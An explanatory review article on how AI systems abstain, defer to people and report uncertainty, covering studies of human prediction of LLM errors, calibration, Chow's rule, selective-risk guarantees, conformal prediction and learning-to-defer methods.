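# Abstention, Deferral and Self-Reported Uncertainty When People Cannot Predict an AI's Errors

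## Why might a model have to flag its own errors?

An AI system can mark the outputs it is likely to get wrong by abstaining, deferring or reporting uncertainty. It abstains when it declines to answer, defers when it passes the case to another decision-maker (usually a person, sometimes a stronger model), and reports uncertainty when it indicates how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers have studied these methods for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into fixed categories), for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and for agents (models that work on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on an environment).

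A model might have to flag its own errors because people who delegate work to it seldom check all of the output. Checking every figure in a report can take as long as writing the report, so they check only part of it, and they have to choose that part by guessing where the model goes wrong. An hour of checking removes most of the errors if they guess well. Otherwise, they spend the hour on correct output and the errors go out under their names.

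People can usually guess which tasks a colleague will do well, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can consolidate a company's accounts, for example, can also add up a column of numbers. Language models don't follow this pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic treatment of the problem, starts from the observation that a model can give a correct answer to one prompt and an equally plausible but wrong answer to a similar-looking one, and that users do not at first know where the weak spots are. Such a model can be very good on average and still hard to use. Published test scores help little, because they are averages too. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that conventional testing has shown limited power to predict success on a single instance, which is what a user needs to judge.

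### How well people guess

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM series) on five sets of questions: additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the largest city within some distance of another, science questions from basic to graduate level, and data-handling tasks such as reformatting a list. Each model received each question in 15 natural phrasings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Scripts sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals, hedges and replies that did not answer the question.

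The study places questions on a scale of human difficulty. In a first survey, participants, mostly non-experts, said how hard they expected questions to be. The researchers then picked the measurable feature that best matched those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and rescaled it from 0 to 100 to represent the percentage of people expected to fail. Plotting a model's answers along that scale shows whether it fails where people think it will.

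Human intuition about difficulty partly predicts a model's errors, since correctness fell as difficulty rose for almost every model and domain. But the models were not reliable at any level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The models also seldom avoided answering more often as questions got harder. Avoidance was common in the earliest models but almost disappeared in GPT-4, largely replaced by wrong answers. However, much of the early avoidance was stray text rather than an admission of ignorance, so the decline may overstate what was lost.

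A second survey tested whether people could spot the errors when they saw a model's output. Participants marked each output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The researchers found a safe region, where participants rarely accepted wrong answers, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. Participants could recognise that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, a news report on the study, puts the typical share of wrong answers marked correct at 10 to 40 percent.

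Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people extrapolate from one answer to the next, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured which questions people find hard. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that takes people from what they saw to what they expect. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions led to no change in the estimate, so they sampled more of the pairs likely to produce one.

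They also use a hypothetical example to show why this matters. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will also give it single-variable problems, and will end up with a higher error rate than someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic.

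To score real models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's belief changes, and used its estimates in place of people. The score rewards belief in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. With *y* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* for the belief, it is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

averaged over question pairs and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). At α = 1 that user is content with even odds; at α = 99 she wants 99%. For the even-odds user GPT-4 came first of eight models, at 0.569. For the 99% user it came last, at 0.379, behind even the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca at 0.392. The likely reason is that a capable model usually gets the observed question right, people raise their expectations, and the wrong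 answers that remain meet less doubt.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. The eight scores at the 99% setting differ by barely more than 0.01, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs and BERT's predictions of what people believe. The level of the scores is more informative than their ranking. At α = 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers. All eight models, strong and weak, scored near 0.38, which implies that people would have given their wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

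Both studies used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and their contemporaries, so their error rates are out of date. Newer models are still unevenly reliable, though the evidence for this varies in quality. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures from OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models, but these are anecdotes and give no rate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) provides stronger evidence. Its researchers cleaned standard tests of faulty questions and checked every remaining error by hand, and almost every frontier model still made mistakes on almost every test. Small changes in wording also still affect performance. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 obeyed instructions about the number of words 96.0% of the time on ordinary scoring and 88.0% on a stricter score that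 includes small variations of the prompt. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

Follow-up studies disagree somewhat about how people respond to AI errors. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people expect AI to find the same tasks difficult that humans do. They therefore treat a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the system is bad in general, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is good. If so, errors on easy tasks should put users off more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram tool with errors planted at rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the tool less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors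 on hard ones. Both results may stand, because the second study tested only one diagram tool and measured use rather than belief.

Reading a model's reasoning does not seem to let people predict its errors. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered multiple-choice questions about which steps in a reasoning text depended on which. They averaged 29.0%, a little above chance, and nobody reached 50%. People can predict some algorithms. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 61% of participants formed a largely or fully correct mental model of an algorithm when its rule was "available, compact, and aligned", compared with under 1% otherwise. Nobody has yet given users a compact rule for when a large language model will make errors.

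### Moving the guess into the model

If users cannot predict which outputs will be wrong, the system may be able to. It has information they lack, such as the probabilities it computed while producing the answer, and it can answer the same question many times and compare the results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides direct evidence that this can help, since people's confidence in a model's answers was worse calibrated than the model's own. *SciPredict* (2026) provides evidence the other way. It tested models on predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and the models' reported confidence did not distinguish their right predictions from their wrong ones, while experts' ratings of how difficult and how feasible each prediction was did track the models' accuracy.

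The three forms of flag differ mainly in who decides what happens next. With abstention, the system decides, and the user gets no answer. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) define abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer, including refusals based on human values. Only refusals based on a predicted error matter here, and a model that declines a harmful request isn't predicting one. Deferral passes the decision to someone else and takes up their time. A stated uncertainty leaves the decision to the reader, who has to know how to use it. For agents, timing also matters. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents' mistakes tend to be early, confident and irreversible, so a score at the final step arrives too late.

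### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number that accompanies an output and should track how likely the output is to be correct. Its usefulness depends on two separate properties.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are correct. Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models stated 88% confidence on average but got 79% right, and their overconfidence grew with difficulty.

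Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1.0 is perfect.

Calibrated confidence scores don't help a reviewer decide what to check unless they also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A reviewer with time to check 50 of its answers out of 100 can only pick at random, and finds 15 of the 30 errors on average. Suppose a second model is also right on 70 of 100 answers, but gives 96% confidence to 50 answers, of which 48 are correct, and 44%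 to the other 50, of which 22 are correct. It is just as well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.81, and a reviewer who checks the 50 answers with 44% confidence finds 28 of the 30 errors.

The opposite failure can also happen. If a model gives 99% confidence to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1.0, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value won't check any of the answers.

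The AUROC of 0.81 in the invented example above is about what current methods achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published figures for realistic factual questions and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. But the example makes current methods look better than they are. Withholding the 44% answers in the example cuts the error rate from 30% to 4% and loses 22 of 70 correct answers. According to the review, a real model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

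A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its errors. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 language models psychological tests with human results for comparison, and their stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.573, against 0.714 for people. For the 41 models with usable answer-option probabilities, those probabilities reached 0.763, so they contained some information that the stated confidence did not. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures, though Anthropic's Claude models were an exception.

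### What a flag has to achieve

For a model's flags to do the work that human foresight cannot, four things have to be true.

1. The signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The hard cases are confident errors, wrong answers given with high confidence, which pass any threshold set on that confidence. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could rate the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that their ratings barely tracked their own success.

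2. The system acts on the signal or reports it. These can come apart. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models fabricated evidence about questions nobody could answer, and they often committed to an answer. When told to classify the question first, they labelled it unknowable 90% of the time at the heaviest dose of evidence, and after applying that label they went on to commit in only 4 of 910 cases. The judgement was available all along, and nothing in the default behaviour made use of it.

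3. The recipient does better on the flagged cases. This is easy to take for granted. But in the data of Zhou and colleagues, models failed more often on the questions people expected to find hard, so a good flag may well send a reviewer the cases where she is weakest too. If she does no better than the model, deferral has cost her time and bought nothing.

4. People respond sensibly, both to flagged cases and to unflagged ones. A flag that users ignore is wasted, and a missing flag that they read as a guarantee may leave them worse off than no flags at all. Nor is sensible doubt the default when an AI is at hand. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered hard questions about films and could decline any of them. Those who could consult a chatbot declined less often than those who could not, even when its advice was wrong and accuracy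 paid.

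## How does a model decide when not to answer?

In selective prediction, the usual method, the system computes a confidence score for its answer and abstains if the score is below a threshold. For a classifier, the score is normally the highest probability the network gives to any category. Free-text answers need other measures, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

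### Chow's rule

Chow's rule gives the best threshold for anyone who can put a price on errors and abstentions. It takes its name from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs *d*, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then costs 1 − *p* on average, because the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Abstaining always costs *d*. So answering is cheaper when 1 − *p* < *d*, which is the same as

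*p* > 1 − *d*.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, *d* is 0.1, and the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A classifier that chooses between two categories always gives the more likely one a probability of at least 0.5, so it should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

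In an earlier paper on machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned separate losses to errors (*e*), rejections (*r*) and correct readings (*c*). These reduce to the simple version with *d* = (*r* − *c*)/(*e* − *c*). No rule that uses the same probabilities can have a lower average loss, because Chow's rule picks the option with the lower expected loss in each case.

The rule needs two inputs that are hard to get. One is *d*, which depends on what happens after the system abstains. It is small if a competent colleague can take the case in a minute and large if nobody is available. The other is the true probability of being right, which the system can only estimate. Suppose the system states 88% confidence in an answer that has a 79% chance of being right, like the average answer of the overconfident models in the previous section. With *d* at 0.15 the threshold is 85%, so the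 system answers when it should abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can put a number on *d*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad a needless handover is compared with a crash. The alternative is to calculate how the model would perform at every possible threshold and choose one based on the results.

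El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supply the definitions for this. They treat a selective classifier as a pair (*f*, *g*), where *f* produces the answer and *g* decides whether to give it. In the simplest case, *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers input *x* and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers:

φ = E[*g*(*x*)].

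Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

*R* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / φ,

where *y* is the correct answer and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each threshold gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk, and plotting these pairs gives the risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold always lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, and it usually lowers the risk too.

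A perfectly calibrated model answering 1,000 questions might be 95% confident on 500 of them and get 25 wrong, 80% confident on 300 and get 60 wrong, and 50% confident on 200 and get 100 wrong.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost if *d* = 0.1 | Total cost if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 185 | 18.5% | 185 | 185 |
| Those at 95% and 80% | 80% | 85 | 10.6% | 105 | 145 |
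| Those at 95% only | 50% | 25 | 5% | 75 | 175 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 100 | 300 |

The best policy minimizes the number of errors plus *d* times the number of abstentions. At *d* = 0.1, Chow's threshold is 90%, so the system should answer only the 500 questions at 95%. At *d* = 0.3, the threshold falls to 70%, so the system should also answer the 300 questions at 80%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower area is better. In the example the area is about 7.9%, if the system answers the questions within each band in random order. A confidence score with no information would give 18.5%, the error rate at full coverage. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give 1.8% rather than zero, because a system that answers everything still makes all 185 errors. The area averages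 over thresholds that nobody would use, so papers usually report the coverage at a fixed error rate too.

The risk-coverage curve measures only discrimination, while Chow's rule also requires calibration. If the model in the example halved all its scores, the curve would stay the same, but a user who applied Chow's rule to the halved scores at *d* = 0.1 would never get an answer.

A user who has no value for *d* can instead set a target for selective risk and ask for the highest coverage that meets it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model. The two can lead to different decisions. With a target of 10%, the system in the example could answer all 500 questions at 95% and a random 250 of the 300 at 80%, making 75 errors in 750 answers, or exactly 10%. But at *d* = 0.1, those 250 extra answers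 raise the total cost from 75 to 100. Each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the target allows them only because the safer answers lower the average error rate.

### Turning a threshold into a guarantee

The figures above are counts from a sample, and the next 1,000 questions will give different ones. To make a promise about future cases, the developer needs a held-out set of labelled examples that were not used to train the model. The developer runs the system on this set and counts the number of answers that pass the threshold, *n*, and the number of those that are wrong, *k*.

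The next step is to ask how high the true selective risk could be without making such a good result implausible. If the true risk were *b*, the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors among *n* accepted cases would be

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k*.

This probability falls as *b* rises, and the upper bound is the value of *b* at which it equals δ, the chance of a false guarantee that the developer will accept. With δ = 0.05, the true risk is below the bound with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and it is exact for counts of this kind.

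If there are no errors, the sum has one term and the equation becomes (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. For 300 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, *b* is 0.99%. So if a system makes no mistakes in 300 answers, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. A single mistake raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error. Only accepted cases count, so a system that abstains on half of its questions needs twice as many labelled examples.

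Some methods instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate. This bound is easier to compute but much looser when errors are rare. For 300 cases without an error, it is 7.1%. In the worked example, with 25 errors in 500 answers, the observed rate is 5%, the exact bound is about 7%, and Hoeffding's bound is 10.5%.

A developer who tries 100 thresholds on the same held-out set and keeps the best-looking one may have picked one that did well by chance. The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. For 100 thresholds, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% then takes about 760 accepted cases without an error, rather than 300. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this correction smaller with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds and so needs only 13 tests for 5,000 labelled cases.

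They applied the method to image classifiers, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network had a 6.5% error rate when it classified every image. With a target error rate of 1%, it still classified 78.6% of the test images, and its observed error rate on those was 0.92%. On harder tasks, the networks classified a much smaller share of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the share was 21% at a 2% target. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a stronger network classified 49% of the images at a 5% target and 26% at 2%. In these tests, the observed error rate stayed below the guaranteed one.

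### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction starts from the same kind of held-out set but produces a set of possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, the developer could score each option by 1 minus the probability that the model gave it, so that implausible options score high. With 99 held-out questions, the developer lists the scores of the 99 correct options from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. For a new question, the system returns every option that scores no higher than the cut-off. The score of the new question's correct option is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains that option with a probability of at least 90%. The system can abstain whenever the set has more than one option. Roboticists use the same idea to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

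This works for any model and any data, as long as the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have come in is equally likely. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers that apply conformal methods to language models and sorted them into six groups, one of which is conformal abstention. On average, methods that use only the model's outputs worked better than methods that use its internal probabilities, the opposite of what they had expected.

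Conformal papers use "coverage" to mean the probability that the set contains the right answer, which differs from the coverage defined above. A 90% guarantee for the sets does not imply a 10% error rate among the answers a system gives. Suppose a system answers the 600 of 1,000 questions whose sets contain one option and abstains on the other 400. The guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the right answer. If all 100 misses fall among the 600 single-option sets, the selective risk is 16.7%.

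More recent work therefore controls selective risk directly. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) works with any uncertainty score. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and, among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, chooses the one that lets through the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a score that measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning. For each model, they randomly split the data 100 times into one part for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

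The guarantee required less abstention when the model was already accurate. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 11.5% of all questions, and it answered 72% of them with a 5% target and the exact bound. Qwen2.5-3B, which was wrong on 16.3%, answered 24%, and the method found no threshold for it in 34 of the 100 splits. With Hoeffding's bound, the method never found a threshold that met the 5% target for six of the seven models.

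The guarantee also has a weakness when the target is barely attainable. It ensures that, with high probability, the method either returns no threshold or returns one that meets the target. Splits without a threshold therefore count as successes, and the splits that produce one may be those where chance made the error rate look low. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits. In those, the model answered about 4% of the questions, with an average error rate of 5.5%. In nearly all other settings, the average error rate stayed below the target.

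The experiments also depart from the theorem by skipping a correction in its proof, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction if it checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their published procedure instead goes through every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, so the reported results support the method empirically but don't quite have the proven guarantee.

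These methods don't make the underlying score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the score ranks answers poorly, a model can meet a strict target only by abstaining on most questions. Some researchers therefore try to improve the score itself. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* introduced SelectLLM, which builds selective prediction into fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The paper reports better results than standard baselines on three question-answering tests.

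### When new questions differ from the old ones

Results on a held-out set are evidence only about similar cases, but users ask about new subjects and word their questions in new ways. People won't notice this change from the confidence scores alone, because a model can be just as confident on unfamiliar material.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured the effect with BERT, the small language model that Vafa and colleagues also used. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions answered by marking a passage in a Wikipedia article, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 40% and 50% on most of the others. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, an answer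 to a SQuAD question was about 80% likely to be right, and an answer to an unfamiliar one about 45%. A developer who had checked that level on SQuAD would have expected about one answer in five to be wrong, but more than half of the answers to unfamiliar questions would have been wrong.

Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions caused most of the difficulty. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all came from a new set, the model's raw probabilities ranked its answers nearly as well as any other method the researchers tried. But in the mixture, inflated confidence put some unfamiliar questions above familiar ones that the model would have got right. As a result, the system could answer only 48.2% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

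As a remedy, they trained a second, smaller model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the first one was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on SQuAD and one other question set, never the one used in the test. Coverage rose to 56.1% at the same accuracy. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%, so most of the gain did not come from the unfamiliar questions. A perfect ranking of the same model's answers would have allowed 74.9%, so the calibrator closed less than a third of the gap. It also offers no guarantee for a domain where nobody has labelled any answers.

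A confidence threshold is also bad at spotting questions that have no answer. Wen and colleagues treat a question having no answer as a separate reason to abstain, and Kamath and colleagues' results support this. On a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, the calibrator scored 54.0, against 48.9 for always giving the most common response. The unanswerable questions looked much like the answerable ones, so low confidence did not identify them.

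A guarantee also depends on the labels in the held-out set. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident TriviaQA answers that had been graded as mistakes and found that 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly in the words marked. Such grading errors make a system look worse than it is, but automatic grading can also make it look better. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its text was similar enough to the reference answer, so their bound applies to dissimilar answers, and a wrong answer in similar words can be counted as correct.

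### When the average hides a group

A system can meet its target and still fail some of the people who use it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. The model then does worst on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

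On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more. But on CelebA, photographs of celebrities that the model sorted by hair colour, accuracy fell for the worst-performing group, because the model's most confident answers about that group were also the most likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of questions the model answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The worst groups would have done better if the system had given the same number of right and wrong answers but distributed its abstentions at random.

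Jones and colleagues explain this with a plot of each group's answers, in which right answers go to the right of zero and wrong answers to the left, each at a distance equal to its confidence. Abstaining removes the answers in a strip around zero. If a group's plot is bell-shaped and its accuracy is above 50%, the centre of the bell lies to the right of zero, and widening the strip leaves a growing share of right answers. If its accuracy is below 50%, the centre lies to the left, and widening the strip leaves a growing share of wrong answers. They prove this for a broad family of symmetric shapes. The real data were not always symmetric, and on the chest X-rays accuracy for the worst group first rose and then fell.

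As a remedy, they also trained the model to do as well as possible on its worst group rather than on average. Its accuracy then became similar across groups, and abstaining improved accuracy for all of them. But the method requires a group label for each training example, so the developer must identify the groups beforehand.

### What an average guarantee cannot cover

A bound on selective risk applies to the accepted answers as a whole, not to each one, even if the data never change and all groups do equally well. In the worked example, the 10% target let through 250 answers that each had a 20% chance of being wrong, so a user who received one of them faced twice the target risk.

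Developers can make the guarantee more specific by giving each kind of question its own threshold and held-out set, but this requires more labelling. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most about 1% for each of ten kinds would take at least 3,000 accepted cases with no errors, and more if all ten guarantees must hold at once. Each guarantee would still be an average over different questions.

In theory, a learner can guarantee that every answer is correct, under much stronger assumptions. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a setting where every label is correct and the true rule that produces the labels belongs to a known set of candidates. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples, and answers a new case only if all the remaining candidates agree on it. The true rule is always among them, so an answer is never wrong. If the set is finite, the share of cases on which the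 learner abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples.

With an infinite list, a learner that must never err may have to abstain on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct data on which this happens even for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They conclude that systems aiming for very small risks may in general have to abstain very often. If the data have a more regular shape, such as a mixture of bell curves, the learner can still give a useful number of answers. But a developer who relies on this has to know the shape of the data in advance, and nobody knows it for open-ended questions to a language model.

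## When should a case go to a person or a stronger model?

After a system abstains, someone usually still has to decide the case. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. But a doctor who takes over from a diagnostic model knows some diseases better than others, and may do worse than the model on a few. In learning to defer, the developer accounts for this by training the rule for passing cases on with data about both the person's errors and the model's.

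### The rule for deferring

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the method. In their set-up, a model sees each case first and either decides it or passes it to a decision-maker whom the developer cannot retrain, and who may have information the model lacks. Training minimises the total loss of the pair:

Σ [(1 − *s*) · ℓ(*y*, *m*) + *s* · ℓ(*y*, *h*) + *s* · *c*].

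The sum runs over the training cases. For each case, *y* is the correct answer, *m* is the model's answer, *h* is the person's answer, and *s* is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and *c* is the penalty for asking the person. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the sum is the number of wrong final answers, whether from the model or the person, plus *c* for each deferral.

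The best rule follows directly. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give it for any fixed model. For a case *x*, the system should defer when

E[ℓ(*y*, *m*) | *x*] − E[ℓ(*y*, *h*) | *x*] ≥ *c*,

which means that the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least the cost of asking. When every error costs 1, the system should defer if the person's chance of being right is higher than the model's by *c* or more.

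If a model is 60% likely to be right on a case and a person is 50% likely, the model should keep the case even if asking the person takes no effort, because deferring would add one error for every ten such cases. If the model is 90% likely to be right and the person 99%, deferring prevents nine errors in a hundred cases, so it is worthwhile as long as the burden of asking is less than 9% of the harm of an error. When the burden is that small, a system that defers only below 80% confidence would get both cases wrong, because it would defer the first and keep the second.

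A confidence threshold is still correct in one situation, when the person has the same expected loss α on every case. The rule then becomes "defer when the model's expected loss is at least α + *c*", which is Chow's rule with *d* = α + *c*. Madras and colleagues prove the matching result for the training objective. A developer who uses a plain threshold is therefore assuming that the person does equally well on every case.

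Whether a model should defer to a doctor depends on the doctor's accuracy as well as its own. For example, a model might be poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and learn to pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. For diseases the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its uncertainty alone would justify. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

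Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with three simulated decision-makers, because records of real decisions were hard to get and evaluate. One was accurate, one was heavily biased, and one was inconsistent on some groups. The researchers report that learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, less biased or both, even with the flawed decision-makers.

### Training a model to defer

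The rule requires two probabilities for each case. The developer doesn't know them, so a model has to learn them, or at least learn which is larger. Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because that number changes in jumps and has no slope for the algorithm to follow. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, produces the optimal rule.

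Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that surrogates in use at the time were not consistent. One was an extension of the approach of Madras and colleagues to any number of categories. For each training case it is

*r*₀ · (−log *p*) + *r*₁ · 1[*h* ≠ *y*],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The weights *r*₀ and *r*₁ add up to 1 and represent keeping the case and deferring it. The term 1[*h* ≠ *y*] is 1 if the person was wrong and 0 otherwise.

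The two halves use different units, a logarithm for the model and a count of errors for the person. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model correctly judges them 60% and 40% likely. Its average log loss is 0.67, although it would be wrong only 40% of the time. A person who guesses at random has an error rate of 0.5. Since 0.5 is less than 0.67, training pushes the system to defer to the person, who is less accurate than the model.

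In Mozannar and Sontag's image experiments, the mismatch caused the opposite failure, and the system learned never to defer. The network fitted its training images so well that its log loss fell to nearly zero, while the expert's error count stayed the same. Some surrogate losses from earlier work on abstention were consistent for two categories, but other researchers had already proved that they could not be extended to more categories and stay consistent.

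Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more category. The network produces a score *g* for each of the *K* ordinary categories and one for "defer", and the loss is

*L* = −log(e^*g*(*y*) / *S*) − 1[*h* = *y*] · log(e^*g*(defer) / *S*),

where *S* is the sum of e^*g* over all *K* + 1 options. If the person was wrong on a training case, the second term disappears and the network learns only the correct category. If the person was right, the network has an incentive to raise the score for "defer" as well.

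Let η be the true probability of a category and *a* the probability that the person is right. At the minimum of this loss, each category receives a share of η/(1 + *a*) and "defer" receives *a*/(1 + *a*). The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the largest share when *a* is larger than the highest η, which is the optimal rule when asking the person carries no penalty. In the 60% case with a 50% person, the shares are 40% for the model's answer, 27% for the other answer and 33% for "defer", so the model keeps the case. In the 90% case with a 99% person, they are 45%, 5% and 50%, so the system defers.

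A simpler method, also consistent, is to train one model to do the task and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare their confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model never adapts to the person. They describe two groups of cases that a simple model cannot fit at the same time. If the person is perfect on one group, the model should specialise in the other, but training it alone on both groups produces a model that fits neither.

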